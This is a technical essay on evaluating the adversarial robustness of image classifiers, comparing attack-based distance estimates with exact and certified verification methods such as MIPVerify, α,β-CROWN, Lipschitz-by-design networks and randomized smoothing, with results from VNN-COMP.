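The exact distances came from MIPVerify, the solver introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It gives each ReLU unit a yes-or-no variable that records whether the unit passes its input on or outputs zero. With all these variables fixed, the network is linear and the nearest adversarial example is easy to find. The solver works through the combinations, discarding whole groups that cannot contain a closer example than the best found so far. It stops when the distance to that example matches a proved lower bound on d*, which proves that no adversarial example is closer. On every network in the 2017 tests, it found adversarial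 examples that PGD had missed. Marro and Lombardi's comparison took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one per image-network pair.

The pool's distances were on average 4.09% too long on MNIST and 2.21% too long on CIFAR-10. The error was below 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, for 79.81% of the MNIST images and 98.40% of the CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line between the attack distances and the exact ones for each network. The average R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. R² is the square of Pearson's correlation here, so the correlations averaged above 0.99.

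| Attack | MNIST: mean overestimate | MNIST: R² | CIFAR-10: mean overestimate | CIFAR-10: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| CW | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| BIM | 10.9% | 0.966 | 20.0% | 0.934 |
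| All seven | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |

The pool was much more accurate than any of its members. An attack's own average error doesn't reliably show how much it adds to the pool. On MNIST, Brendel–Bethge was less accurate than PGD, but removing it raised the pool's error from 4.09% to 6.76%, more than removing any other attack did. Removing FGSM and uniform noise made almost no difference. Extra computation didn't help much either. With faster settings, the seven attacks ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer, and the pool's average error was 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

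On CIFAR-10, uniform noise was a very poor attack, needing about 13 times the true distance d* on average, yet its distances correlated well with d* (R² of 0.910, or a Pearson correlation of about 0.95). An image far from any class boundary needs more random noise to be misclassified, as well as a larger deliberate change, so even a very poor attack may track d* quite closely. A high correlation between attacks is therefore weak evidence that any of them comes near the true distance.

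The 1/255 figures also make the attacks look somewhat more accurate than they are. FGSM overestimated the CIFAR-10 distances by nearly a third, but was within 1/255 for 69% of the images because the distances were small. On one of the networks with ordinary training, the largest was only about 0.03, or 8/255.

The pool's average error was higher for all six architectures after adversarial training, which produces the attack-resistant networks people most want to evaluate. The largest increase was on a small MNIST network, from 4.52% to 8.76%, where the pool came within 1/255 of the true distance for fewer than half the images. Errors did not grow with network size in this narrow range, and the largest of the three MNIST architectures had the smallest errors.

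### Correcting the distance for one image

Suppose the pool breaks an MNIST image with a change of 8.5/255, and we want to know whether the image is robust at 8/255. The average error on MNIST is 4.09%, so we divide by 1.0409 and get an estimated d* of 8.17/255, which suggests the image is robust. But if the network is the one with an average error of 8.76%, the estimate is 7.82/255, which suggests it is not. We therefore need the average error for the network being tested, and even that can mislead, because the pool overestimates some images' distances by more than the average.

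Marro and Lombardi therefore suggest a more cautious correction. If a is the distance that the pool found, the corrected distance is

α₁ · a + α₀,

and quantile regression chooses α₁ and α₀ so that a stated share of the true distances falls below the line. At the 1% quantile, 99% of the images in the fitting set are at least as robust as the line implies. Take invented values of α₁ = 0.92 and α₀ = −0.1/255. The corrected distance for our image is then 0.92 × 8.5/255 − 0.1/255 = 7.72/255, and the image fails the check at 8/255. To pass, it would need an attack distance above about 8.8/255. The price of this caution is that some robust images fail too.

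The line was fitted on four fifths of the images and checked on the rest, for 18 networks and two versions of the pool. In 35 of the 36 cases, between 0.91% and 1.30% of the true distances fell below the 1% line. In the remaining case, 4.14% did. The correction is therefore quite dependable for new images of the same kind on the same network.

A 1% tail still matters when an attacker can choose the image. Among 10,000 such images, about 100 would have a true distance below the corrected one. Every image that wrongly passes the check is in this group, though not every image in the group is breakable at 8/255. If 20 of them are, a random choice would hit one once in 500 tries, which may be tolerable if failures happen by accident. But an attacker who knows the network can run stronger attacks on all 10,000 images in advance and use whichever one breaks. The images that matter most here are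 also more likely to pass the check, because their distances are badly overestimated.

The correction also applies only to the attack programs it was fitted on, so an operator who changed libraries would have to fit the line again. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) tested the attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular software library. All the library's versions of PGD used the whole permitted change instead of stopping once the class changed, so their distances were too long. Stopping early gave much tighter distances.

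Fitting the correction requires exact distances, d*, from the network in question, and this requirement limits the method more than any of its errors. Anyone who can compute d* for a few thousand images on a network can also certify images on it, so the correction only saves computation there. If nobody can compute d* on a network, the correction would have to be fitted on another one.

### Cases missing from the comparison

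Marro and Lombardi gave MIPVerify up to two hours for each of its main runs and dropped the cases in which it had not reached the optimum, an average of 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, MIPVerify finished on every image, but for another it finished on only 56.32% of images with ordinary training and 58.88% with adversarial training.

The dropped cases may well be unusual. Problems tend to be harder for a solver when many ReLU units could be either on or off within the region it has to search, and that region is larger for images with a larger d*. So the missing images may include many of those that look most robust. Attacks could still do well on them, since a problem can be hard for the solver and easy for PGD, but the reported errors don't cover these images. If a correction failed on 1% of the solved cases and 10% of the unsolved ones, its overall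 failure rate would be about 2.5% with the average share of CIFAR-10 cases missing, and about 4.9% on the network with the most missing cases.

Other researchers can narrow this gap using *UG100 Dataset* (2022), in which Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial examples and distances from all seven attacks, along with MIPVerify's bounds and running times. Where the solver stopped early, its lower bound still limits how far d* can be below the attack distance.

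The choice of networks is a more serious limit. ResNet-18, one of the smaller architectures in common use for images, has about 11 million parameters, well over 100 times as many as the largest network here. None of the 18 networks was built to mislead attacks, and the error could be far larger on one that was, because every attack in a pool might miss the same adversarial examples. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their results come from particular classifiers and two datasets, and are not guaranteed to hold for other data or for other defended networks.

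### Counter-Attack

Marro and Lombardi also describe Counter-Attack, a run-time scheme that attacks every incoming input before the system acts on the network's answer. If the attack finds a perturbation within ε that changes the predicted class, the system flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower but more robust judge, such as a person.

With an exact attack, the scheme guarantees that no change of size ε or less can produce a new answer without a flag. Suppose an attacker moves an image x to x', no more than ε away, and the network changes its answer. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x' and has a different class, which makes it an adversarial example for x'. An exact attack on x' will find x or something closer, and the system will flag x'. Marro and Lombardi also proved that getting past the check with larger changes is, in the worst case, a harder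 kind of problem than running it.

The scheme doesn't make a fragile network useful. The CIFAR-10 network's distances ran up to about 8/255, so at that radius the scheme would flag nearly every input. An attacker can also cause flags by moving robust inputs closer to a class boundary, which might matter if people have to review the flagged inputs.

An exact attack is too slow for most systems, and a heuristic one preserves only half of the guarantee. Every flag is still correct, but an unflagged input may also be fragile, so the guarantee no longer protects against attackers. It only ensures that reviewers don't waste time on robust inputs. The cautious correction described above would remove even this assurance, because it would flag an input with an attack distance of 8.5/255 that might be robust at 8/255.

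The calibration also gives less assurance for Counter-Attack than it did in the experiment. Marro and Lombardi fitted their corrections on ordinary test images, but Counter-Attack must handle inputs that an attacker may have prepared. An attacker who knows which heuristic the system runs can look for an x' from which that heuristic fails to find any change of class. The calibration sample included no such inputs, so the 1% tail does not describe them.

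If a method that computes a lower bound on d* replaces the attack, every input that passes is provably robust, but the system may flag robust inputs for which the bound is too weak. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the two methods. An operator could run a fast attack first to catch the clearly fragile inputs, then run the slower lower-bound computation on the rest.

### Networks too large to solve

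Repeating the experiment on larger networks requires exact distances that are mostly unavailable. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, looked for the largest radius at which a complete verifier could prove each image robust. They tried several radii in parallel and cancelled runs that the first results made unnecessary. This worked on 12 widely used MNIST networks. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results.

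We could estimate the missing distances by assuming that they follow a known distribution, but this is least reliable for the networks where it would be most useful. On 11 of the 12 MNIST networks, the distances fitted a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell shape. But Bosman and colleagues found that the distances for most adversarially trained networks did not fit this curve.

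*E-Globe* (2026), a paper on a new verifier, compares margins instead of distances. It fixes the radius at 0.01 or 0.03 and looks for the smallest margin within it on 100 CIFAR-10 cases. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per case, but the margins it found were often more than 0.2 above the minimum, while the paper's own method came within 0.005. One quick attack can therefore be far from the worst case, though the comparison did not test a well-tuned pool of attacks. A loose margin also does not always mean a wrong verdict, since any margin below zero already proves the network fragile.

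Without exact distances, researchers can still compare attacks with each other. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled a pool of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful change instead of testing a fixed radius. For each image they recorded the shortest distance that any attack in the pool found, and called the resulting curve of robust accuracy against radius the attack frontier. They score a smaller set of attacks by how closely its own curve approaches that frontier:

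score = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_F).

Here A is the area under the smaller set's curve, A_F the area under the frontier, and A₀ the area if no attack ever succeeded. Running the full pool takes too much computation for everyday use, so they built ensembles that use fewer queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. At each step, they gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average score most per added query. They built ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries on 17 defended networks, and tested them on 13 others for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

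The ensembles carried over well to the new networks, where their average scores were within 0.4 percentage points of those on the old ones. At 12,000 queries, they matched or beat AutoAttack's scores on all 13 new networks for ℓ1 changes, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. AutoAttack works at one radius at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from ten radii. At the single radius usually reported for ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy.

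A score near 100% means only that the ensemble nearly matches the larger pool of attacks, so it isn't evidence that the distances are nearly exact. If every attack in that pool overestimated every distance by 10%, an ensemble could still score 100%. The ℓ2 results show that such errors can be large. On one ImageNet network, trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble. The ensemble therefore broke almost a quarter of the images that had survived AutoAttack. The two evaluations agree much better for ℓ∞, the norm in Marro and Lombardi's experiment. However, they aren't independent, because the ensemble includes a modified version of AutoAttack's APGD.

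Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their frontiers are empirical estimates that depend on the pool of attacks, and that building them takes a lot of computation beforehand. They also warn that, because all the attacks in the pool use gradients, the method does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain steps without useful gradients.

They also propose a shortcut for choosing between two defences. Suppose an evaluator has tested defence A with 12,000 queries and a new defence B with only 4,000. If B's curve is already below A's at every radius, they recommend rejecting B at once, because further queries can only lower its curve. This is a sensible way to save computation, and it settles how B would compare with A's existing result, but it doesn't prove that B is less robust. Both curves are upper bounds, so a better attack might lower A's curve below B's. To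 rule that out, the evaluator would need a certified lower bound for A that lies above B's curve.

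## The case for requiring a proof

Researchers who build verifiers start from the fact that a safety claim, such as "No change of up to 8/255 alters this decision," covers every input in a set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in an ordinary image file a change of that size allows each value up to 17 settings. The set can therefore contain 17^3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. An attack tries a few thousand of them, and however many it tries, the network may behave differently on the rest, as network B did in its narrow notch.

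A sound bound covers the whole set. If the smallest margin over the set is at least 0.1, the set contains no adversarial examples, so no attack can find one there, including attacks not yet invented. Ladner and colleagues regard such guarantees as essential in safety-critical applications such as robotics. The guarantees help only if useful bounds can be found with an acceptable amount of computation.

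### Bounds for a small network

Take a network with a single input x, two ReLU units and the margin

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.2),

and suppose the attacker can choose any x from −1 to 1. The network is robust if m(x) stays above zero throughout that range.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, computes a range for each unit in turn. The first unit's output is between 0 and 1. The second unit's input is between −0.8 and 1.2, so its output is between 0 and 1.2. The margin is therefore at least 1 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that the margin is positive. It combines the lowest output of the first unit, which requires x to be at most 0, with the highest output of the second, which requires x to be 1.

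Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the conflict. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.8. If x is at least 0, both units output their inputs unchanged, and the margin is 1 + x − (x + 0.2), which equals 0.8. The smallest margin is therefore 0.8, and no adversarial example exists. The proof for x at least 0 works because the network is linear there and the two x terms cancel. Interval arithmetic alone would still give a lower bound of −0.2 on that piece, and would need another split at x = 0.5 to raise the bound above zero. Splitting is practical with one input, but halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

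Linear bound propagation keeps track of x without cutting up the range. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. For a unit whose input z can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound our margin from below, we need the lower line for the first unit, αx, and the upper line for the second, which works out at 0.6x + 0.6. This gives

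m(x) ≥ 1 + αx − (0.6x + 0.6) = 0.4 + (α − 0.6)x.

With α = 0, the bound falls to −0.2 at x = 1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.6, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.4 everywhere, which proves the network robust without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by following gradients, much as an attack does. Every α gives a valid bound, so a poor search can weaken the proof or make it fail, but it can't make the network look more robust than it is, as a poor attack can.

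In larger networks, even the best lines often leave the bound below zero. A complete verifier then continues with branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. If it is positive, the network is robust.
2. Otherwise, run an attack. If it finds a negative margin, report the counterexample.
3. If it does not, choose a ReLU unit that could be either on or off within the set, and split the problem into one case for each.
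4. Compute a new bound for each case, in which that unit is now linear. Discard the cases with positive bounds.
5. Continue splitting the remaining cases until none is left, an attack succeeds or time runs out.

In the small example, splitting on the first unit gives the exact answer of 0.8. In their survey of certification methods, Li and colleagues call a unit stable if it stays on or stays off for every input in the set. Stable units need no splitting, but each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable units can produce about a billion cases.

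Mixed-integer programming, which Marro and Lombardi used for their exact distances, gives the same on-off choices to a general-purpose solver. For a unit with input z and output y, it introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces y to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces y to be 0. Our two units have four on-off combinations, but one is impossible because the first unit cannot be on while the second is off. The smallest margins in the other three are 1, 0.8 and 0.8. A solver usually begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a much easier linear program. Here the linear program gives a bound of 0.4, the same bound as the best choice of α gives.

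### How hard proofs can be

Marro and Lombardi note that proving a ReLU network has no adversarial example is coNP-complete, since finding one is NP-complete. Running the network can confirm an adversarial example, but nobody knows how to write a short proof that none exists for every network without one, and most complexity theorists doubt it can be done. The hardness proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute Boolean formulas. For any formula, one can build a network that has an adversarial example exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

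Marro and Lombardi also proved that making a network robust can be harder than attacking it. The task is to find parameters that keep the decision the same under every allowed change to the input. Even for a single input, this task is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. They suggest this is one reason attackers keep breaking new defences.

These results also imply that, unless P = NP, comparing any polynomial-time score with a threshold gives the wrong answer about robustness for some ReLU networks. A score that always gave the right answer would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. A fast, sound verifier must also fail on some networks, but it returns "unknown" when it does, whereas a score fails without warning the user. This difference is perhaps the best theoretical argument for requiring proof.

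The theorems concern the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi did not consider how often worst-case networks arise in practice. Hard problems of this type can also be manageable at moderate sizes. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition had 100 networks built from random Boolean formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all 100.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

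Another option is to design networks that are easy to certify. CLEVER divides the margin by an estimated Lipschitz constant, so its result can be wrong if the estimate is too low. Multiplying the layers' constants is an easy way to get a safe upper bound on the network's constant. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is at most 1.

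But the product is usually far too large. In the small example, each of the two linear layers has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. The margin at x = 0 is 0.8, which proves a radius of only 0.8/2 = 0.4, even though no change of up to 1 alters the decision. With 20 layers that each had a constant of 2, the product would be about a million.

Lipschitz-by-design networks therefore keep the constant of every layer at or below 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

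- A penalty during training pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. This only brings the constant close to 1, so it gives no strict guarantee.
- A fixed formula turns freely chosen parameters into a matrix that meets the limit. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal.
- A modified training algorithm starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

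If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two class scores can change by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes one ordinary run of the network.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless we know how quickly it can shrink, which is a reason not to compare raw logit margins across networks.

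An architecture called LipNeXt scales this approach to billion-parameter models, but the approach suits some architectures much better than others. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certificates from random samples

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks too large to verify. It replaces the original classifier with a vote over noisy copies of the input.

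1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and run the network on each copy.
2. Use a first, small batch of copies to pick the most common class.
3. Use a fresh, larger batch to compute p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.
4. If p is above one half, certify that no change within the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p) alters the result of the vote.

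Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz bound. Let q be the true probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of the image to the chosen class. Whatever the original network computes, Φ⁻¹(q) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2 per unit. Φ⁻¹(q) starts at 2.33 or more, so the image must move a distance of at least 1.16 before Φ⁻¹(q) reaches zero and the class loses its majority.

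CLEVER also relies on random samples, but it estimates a maximum, which can occur in a band too narrow for any sample to hit. Smoothing estimates an average, which such a band barely affects. So sampling can support a certificate, provided that a theorem connects the sampled quantity to the claim. GREAT Score borrowed a similar theorem but left out the averaging that makes it true.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so an operator has to deploy the vote, which means running the network many times for each image. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. The number of copies limits the radius. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote gives a p of only about 0.99993, and so a radius of at most 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

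More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, give these certified accuracies for plain smoothing on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.25 | 60.2% | 54.1% |
| 0.50 | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| 0.75 | 26.1% | 32.4% |
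| 1.00 | 0% | 23.2% |
| 1.50 | 0% | 9.3% |

These radii are small compared with the perturbations usually allowed under the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. At that radius, plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify fewer than one image in ten.

### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition is the best public record of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. The 2026 round ranked 13, and its main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with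 3,108.

Image classifiers account for 200 of the 209 cases that the winner left unsolved. Two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, make up 77 of them, although the radius was only 1/255. By contrast, three tools solved all 186 cases on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs and advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. When researchers first studied the properties in these cases, some checks took days or never finished, but the time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds.

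The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. In Li and colleagues' survey, only smoothing could handle networks of that size. But some of the 18 properties let the attacker change just one pixel, so the result doesn't show that verifiers can handle the usual threat models on such a network.

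The overall success rate is also hard to generalize, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the cases. For some benchmarks they removed images that were easy to prove robust, which made the task harder. But they also included many networks trained to be easy to verify.

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong. The totals ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. They include missing counterexamples as well as false claims, and Agate's developer blames a late bug for some of its errors.

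Of the tools in the competition, SobolBox comes closest to using a robustness score in place of a proof. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and declares that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers accepted 204 of them. SobolBox also gave two wrong answers, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks. The leading tools found 12 counterexamples there and SobolBox found 10, so it presumably declared the other two cases safe.

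An error rate of about 1% is impressive for such a simple method, but most of these problems had few inputs. The true rate may also be higher, because the organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool refutes it. SobolBox's output did not distinguish the two wrong verdicts from the right ones.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

The paper by Melis and colleagues includes five pairs of networks, one of which is the CIFAR-10 pair compared at a radius of 8/255. Both networks in a pair have the same architecture and ℓ∞ radius, but one had adversarial training and the other had certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. The table shows the results for the networks with certified training and the difference in accuracy between each one and its adversarially trained counterpart. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

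| Images and radius | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Undecided (points) | Ordinary accuracy vs partner (points) | AutoAttack accuracy vs partner (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 | −0.58 | +0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 | −9.46 | −4.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 | −19.86 | −5.30 |
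| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 | −6.72 | −2.02 |

The adversarially trained partners kept between 33% and 99% of their accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images for any of them. Almost all the images that survived the attack are therefore undecided. The proofs show that AutoAttack could have overstated robust accuracy by at most 3.31 points for the networks in the table, but they set no useful limit for their partners.

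An image can be undecided because the bounds are too loose or because the attacks missed an adversarial example, and Melis and colleagues do not separate the two. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a small MNIST network with a 48% upper bound on robust accuracy. One incomplete verifier certified 14% of the images and a second certified 22%, but running them in sequence certified 36%, so the two must have certified almost entirely different images. The second verifier has tighter bounds in principle and should have certified every image the first did, but its calculation failed to converge on some images. At least 14 of the 26 points between the second verifier's result and the upper bound were therefore due to the verifier.

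The 2026 competition allows a broader comparison because one entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation without splitting. SuperSimple left 414 of the 640 cases in four of the image-classification benchmarks undecided. Comparing its totals with the best totals on each benchmark suggests that stronger tools settled 302 of those, 297 with a proof and five with a counterexample. Loose bounds would then explain about 98% of the settled cases that SuperSimple left undecided, and missed attacks would explain the rest.

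This is good evidence that a simple attack is usually right about networks of this kind, but many of them were trained in ways meant to make verification easier. The 112 undecided cases may also have a different mix of outcomes. The pattern was the opposite on a benchmark of traffic-sign networks, whose units output only +1 or −1, which leaves an attack without useful gradients. The winner settled 36 of the 45 cases, all by finding counterexamples. SuperSimple settled none, though it may have been unable to run on them. The four-benchmark count also leaves out a synthetic benchmark whose designers deliberately hid counterexamples from PGD.

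The evidence for adversarially trained networks is only indirect. On Marro and Lombardi's small networks, the pool of attacks rarely overestimated distances by much, even after adversarial training. It also seems unlikely that AutoAttack was wrong about nearly all the images on an MNIST network that kept 98.97% accuracy. Loose bounds probably explain most of the gap for adversarially trained networks too, but nobody has verified enough images on them to say how much of it.

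### What certified training costs

Adversarial training lowers the network's loss on the worst input that an attack can find. That loss is a lower bound on the true worst case. Certified training lowers an upper bound instead, usually one from interval arithmetic. Recent methods combine the two:

loss = (1 − w) · (attack term) + w · (interval term),

where w sets the balance. In Melis and colleagues' version, the attack term compares the network's predictions on attacked images with its adversarially trained partner's predictions on the unaltered ones.

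It may seem odd to train with the loosest bounds available. But Melis and colleagues cite evidence that tighter relaxations make training harder, and that training with intervals produces networks on which intervals are fairly accurate. The small example shows how this is possible. The network

0.8 + ReLU(0.2 − ReLU(x + 0.2))

has the same output as m(x) for every x. Interval arithmetic puts the inner unit between 0 and 1.2, so the outer unit is between 0 and 0.2 and the bound is 0.8, which is exact. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and be equally robust, while a simple verifier succeeds on one and fails on the other. A certified accuracy near zero does not by itself show that a network is fragile.

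Real networks lose accuracy when they become easier to verify. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training lowered both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, though on MNIST the losses were below one point. An operator who requires certificates may therefore get a network that makes more mistakes on ordinary images and, judging by attacks, resists fewer changes.

Certified training sacrifices less accuracy than it used to, at least at small radii. At 2/255, training on intervals alone gave 67.49% ordinary accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy, while Melis and colleagues' method reached 79.21% and 65.08%. One of the networks in the 2026 competition reached 83.54% and 66.04%. Progress has been slower at 8/255, where the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, for a Lipschitz-by-design network called SortNet. Brau and colleagues put the CIFAR-10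 record for accuracy under attack at 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images.

Certified training does not make verification fast either. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained this way, on which α,β-CROWN could spend up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 images. It timed out on 2,994 of them, and these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. On one of the networks, a wider one for CIFAR-10, 14.33% of the images were left undecided.

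Attacks and proofs can also rank networks differently. Melis and colleagues compared their method with another that trains the network to match its partner's internal features instead of its predictions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the feature-based network had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than theirs (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. These ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust, but only theirs is proven robust on more than 60% of the images.

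## Whether a correlation found on some networks holds on others

The correlations reported for attack-independent measures come from small groups of networks: 17 in GREAT Score's main comparison, five to seven at a time for RDI, and 32 for the logit margin. An assessor would apply such a measure to a network outside the group. People who trust these measures expect the correlation to hold for similar networks, but people who require proof object that nobody can tell beforehand which networks are similar enough.

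### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained CIFAR-10 networks for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and varied eight training choices. These were the architecture (one of three), the training method (ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training), the number of attack steps during training, the optimizer, the batch size, and whether to crop and flip the images, add extra data or stop early. All the combinations together give 1,344 networks, since ordinary training has no attack steps to vary. Kim and colleagues computed 17 measures on the training images, eight of them also on attacked copies, and used Kendall's τ to compare each one with the robust generalization gap:

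gap = robust accuracy on training images − robust accuracy on test images.

The gap is how much lower a network's robust accuracy is on new images than on training images, so a small gap doesn't mean that the network is robust. A network with a robust accuracy of 100% on training images and 45% on test images has a gap of 55 points. Another with 50% and 45% has a gap of 5 points but is equally robust on test images. A network that the attack breaks on every image has a gap of zero.

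The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations after ±. The expected sign is the sign the correlation would have if larger margins, smoother outputs, flatter minima and smaller weights went with a smaller gap.

| Measure | Expected sign | τ with gap, all networks | Varying only the architecture | Varying only the training method | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
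| Margin on attacked images | − | 0.79 | 0.59 ± 0.53 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Loss on attacked images | + | −0.78 | −0.59 ± 0.52 | −0.85 ± 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Change in output under attack | + | −0.45 | −0.42 ± 0.53 | −0.36 ± 0.36 | −0.45 |
| Size of the input gradient | + | −0.42 | −0.36 ± 0.56 | −0.29 ± 0.36 | −0.17 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | + | −0.23 | −0.25 ± 0.56 | −0.20 ± 0.41 | −0.40 |
| Path norm (from the weights) | + | 0.35 | 0.22 ± 0.59 | 0.47 ± 0.39 | 0.02 |
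| Sharpness of the minimum | + | −0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.60 | 0.07 ± 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Boundary thickness | − | −0.02 | −0.06 ± 0.61 | 0.05 ± 0.45 | 0.32 |

The first five measures all have the wrong sign. Networks with larger margins on attacked training images, or smoother outputs, had larger gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. But this result partly follows from how the gap is calculated. Robust accuracy reached 100% on the training images and never exceeded 65% on the test images, so only networks with high training robustness can have a very large gap. A measure that correlates with training robustness will therefore correlate with the gap too. With test robust accuracy as the target, the same margin and the two smoothness measures have the sign their supporters would expect.

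An assessor cares about test robust accuracy, which the measures predicted less well. No measure's τ with it exceeded 0.61, so even the best measure put about one pair of networks in five in the wrong order. In linear regressions that Kim and colleagues fitted on the more robust networks, loss on attacked images plus one other measure accounted for 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, but similar regressions accounted for only 4% to 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

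The strongest measures also need attacked images, so they are not attack-independent. Among measures that need no attack, one based on the margin of unaltered training images best predicted test robust accuracy, with a τ of 0.44. Networks whose low-end margins were closer to zero tended to be more robust, which is the opposite of what one might hope. Adversarial training usually makes a network less confident, which may explain this.

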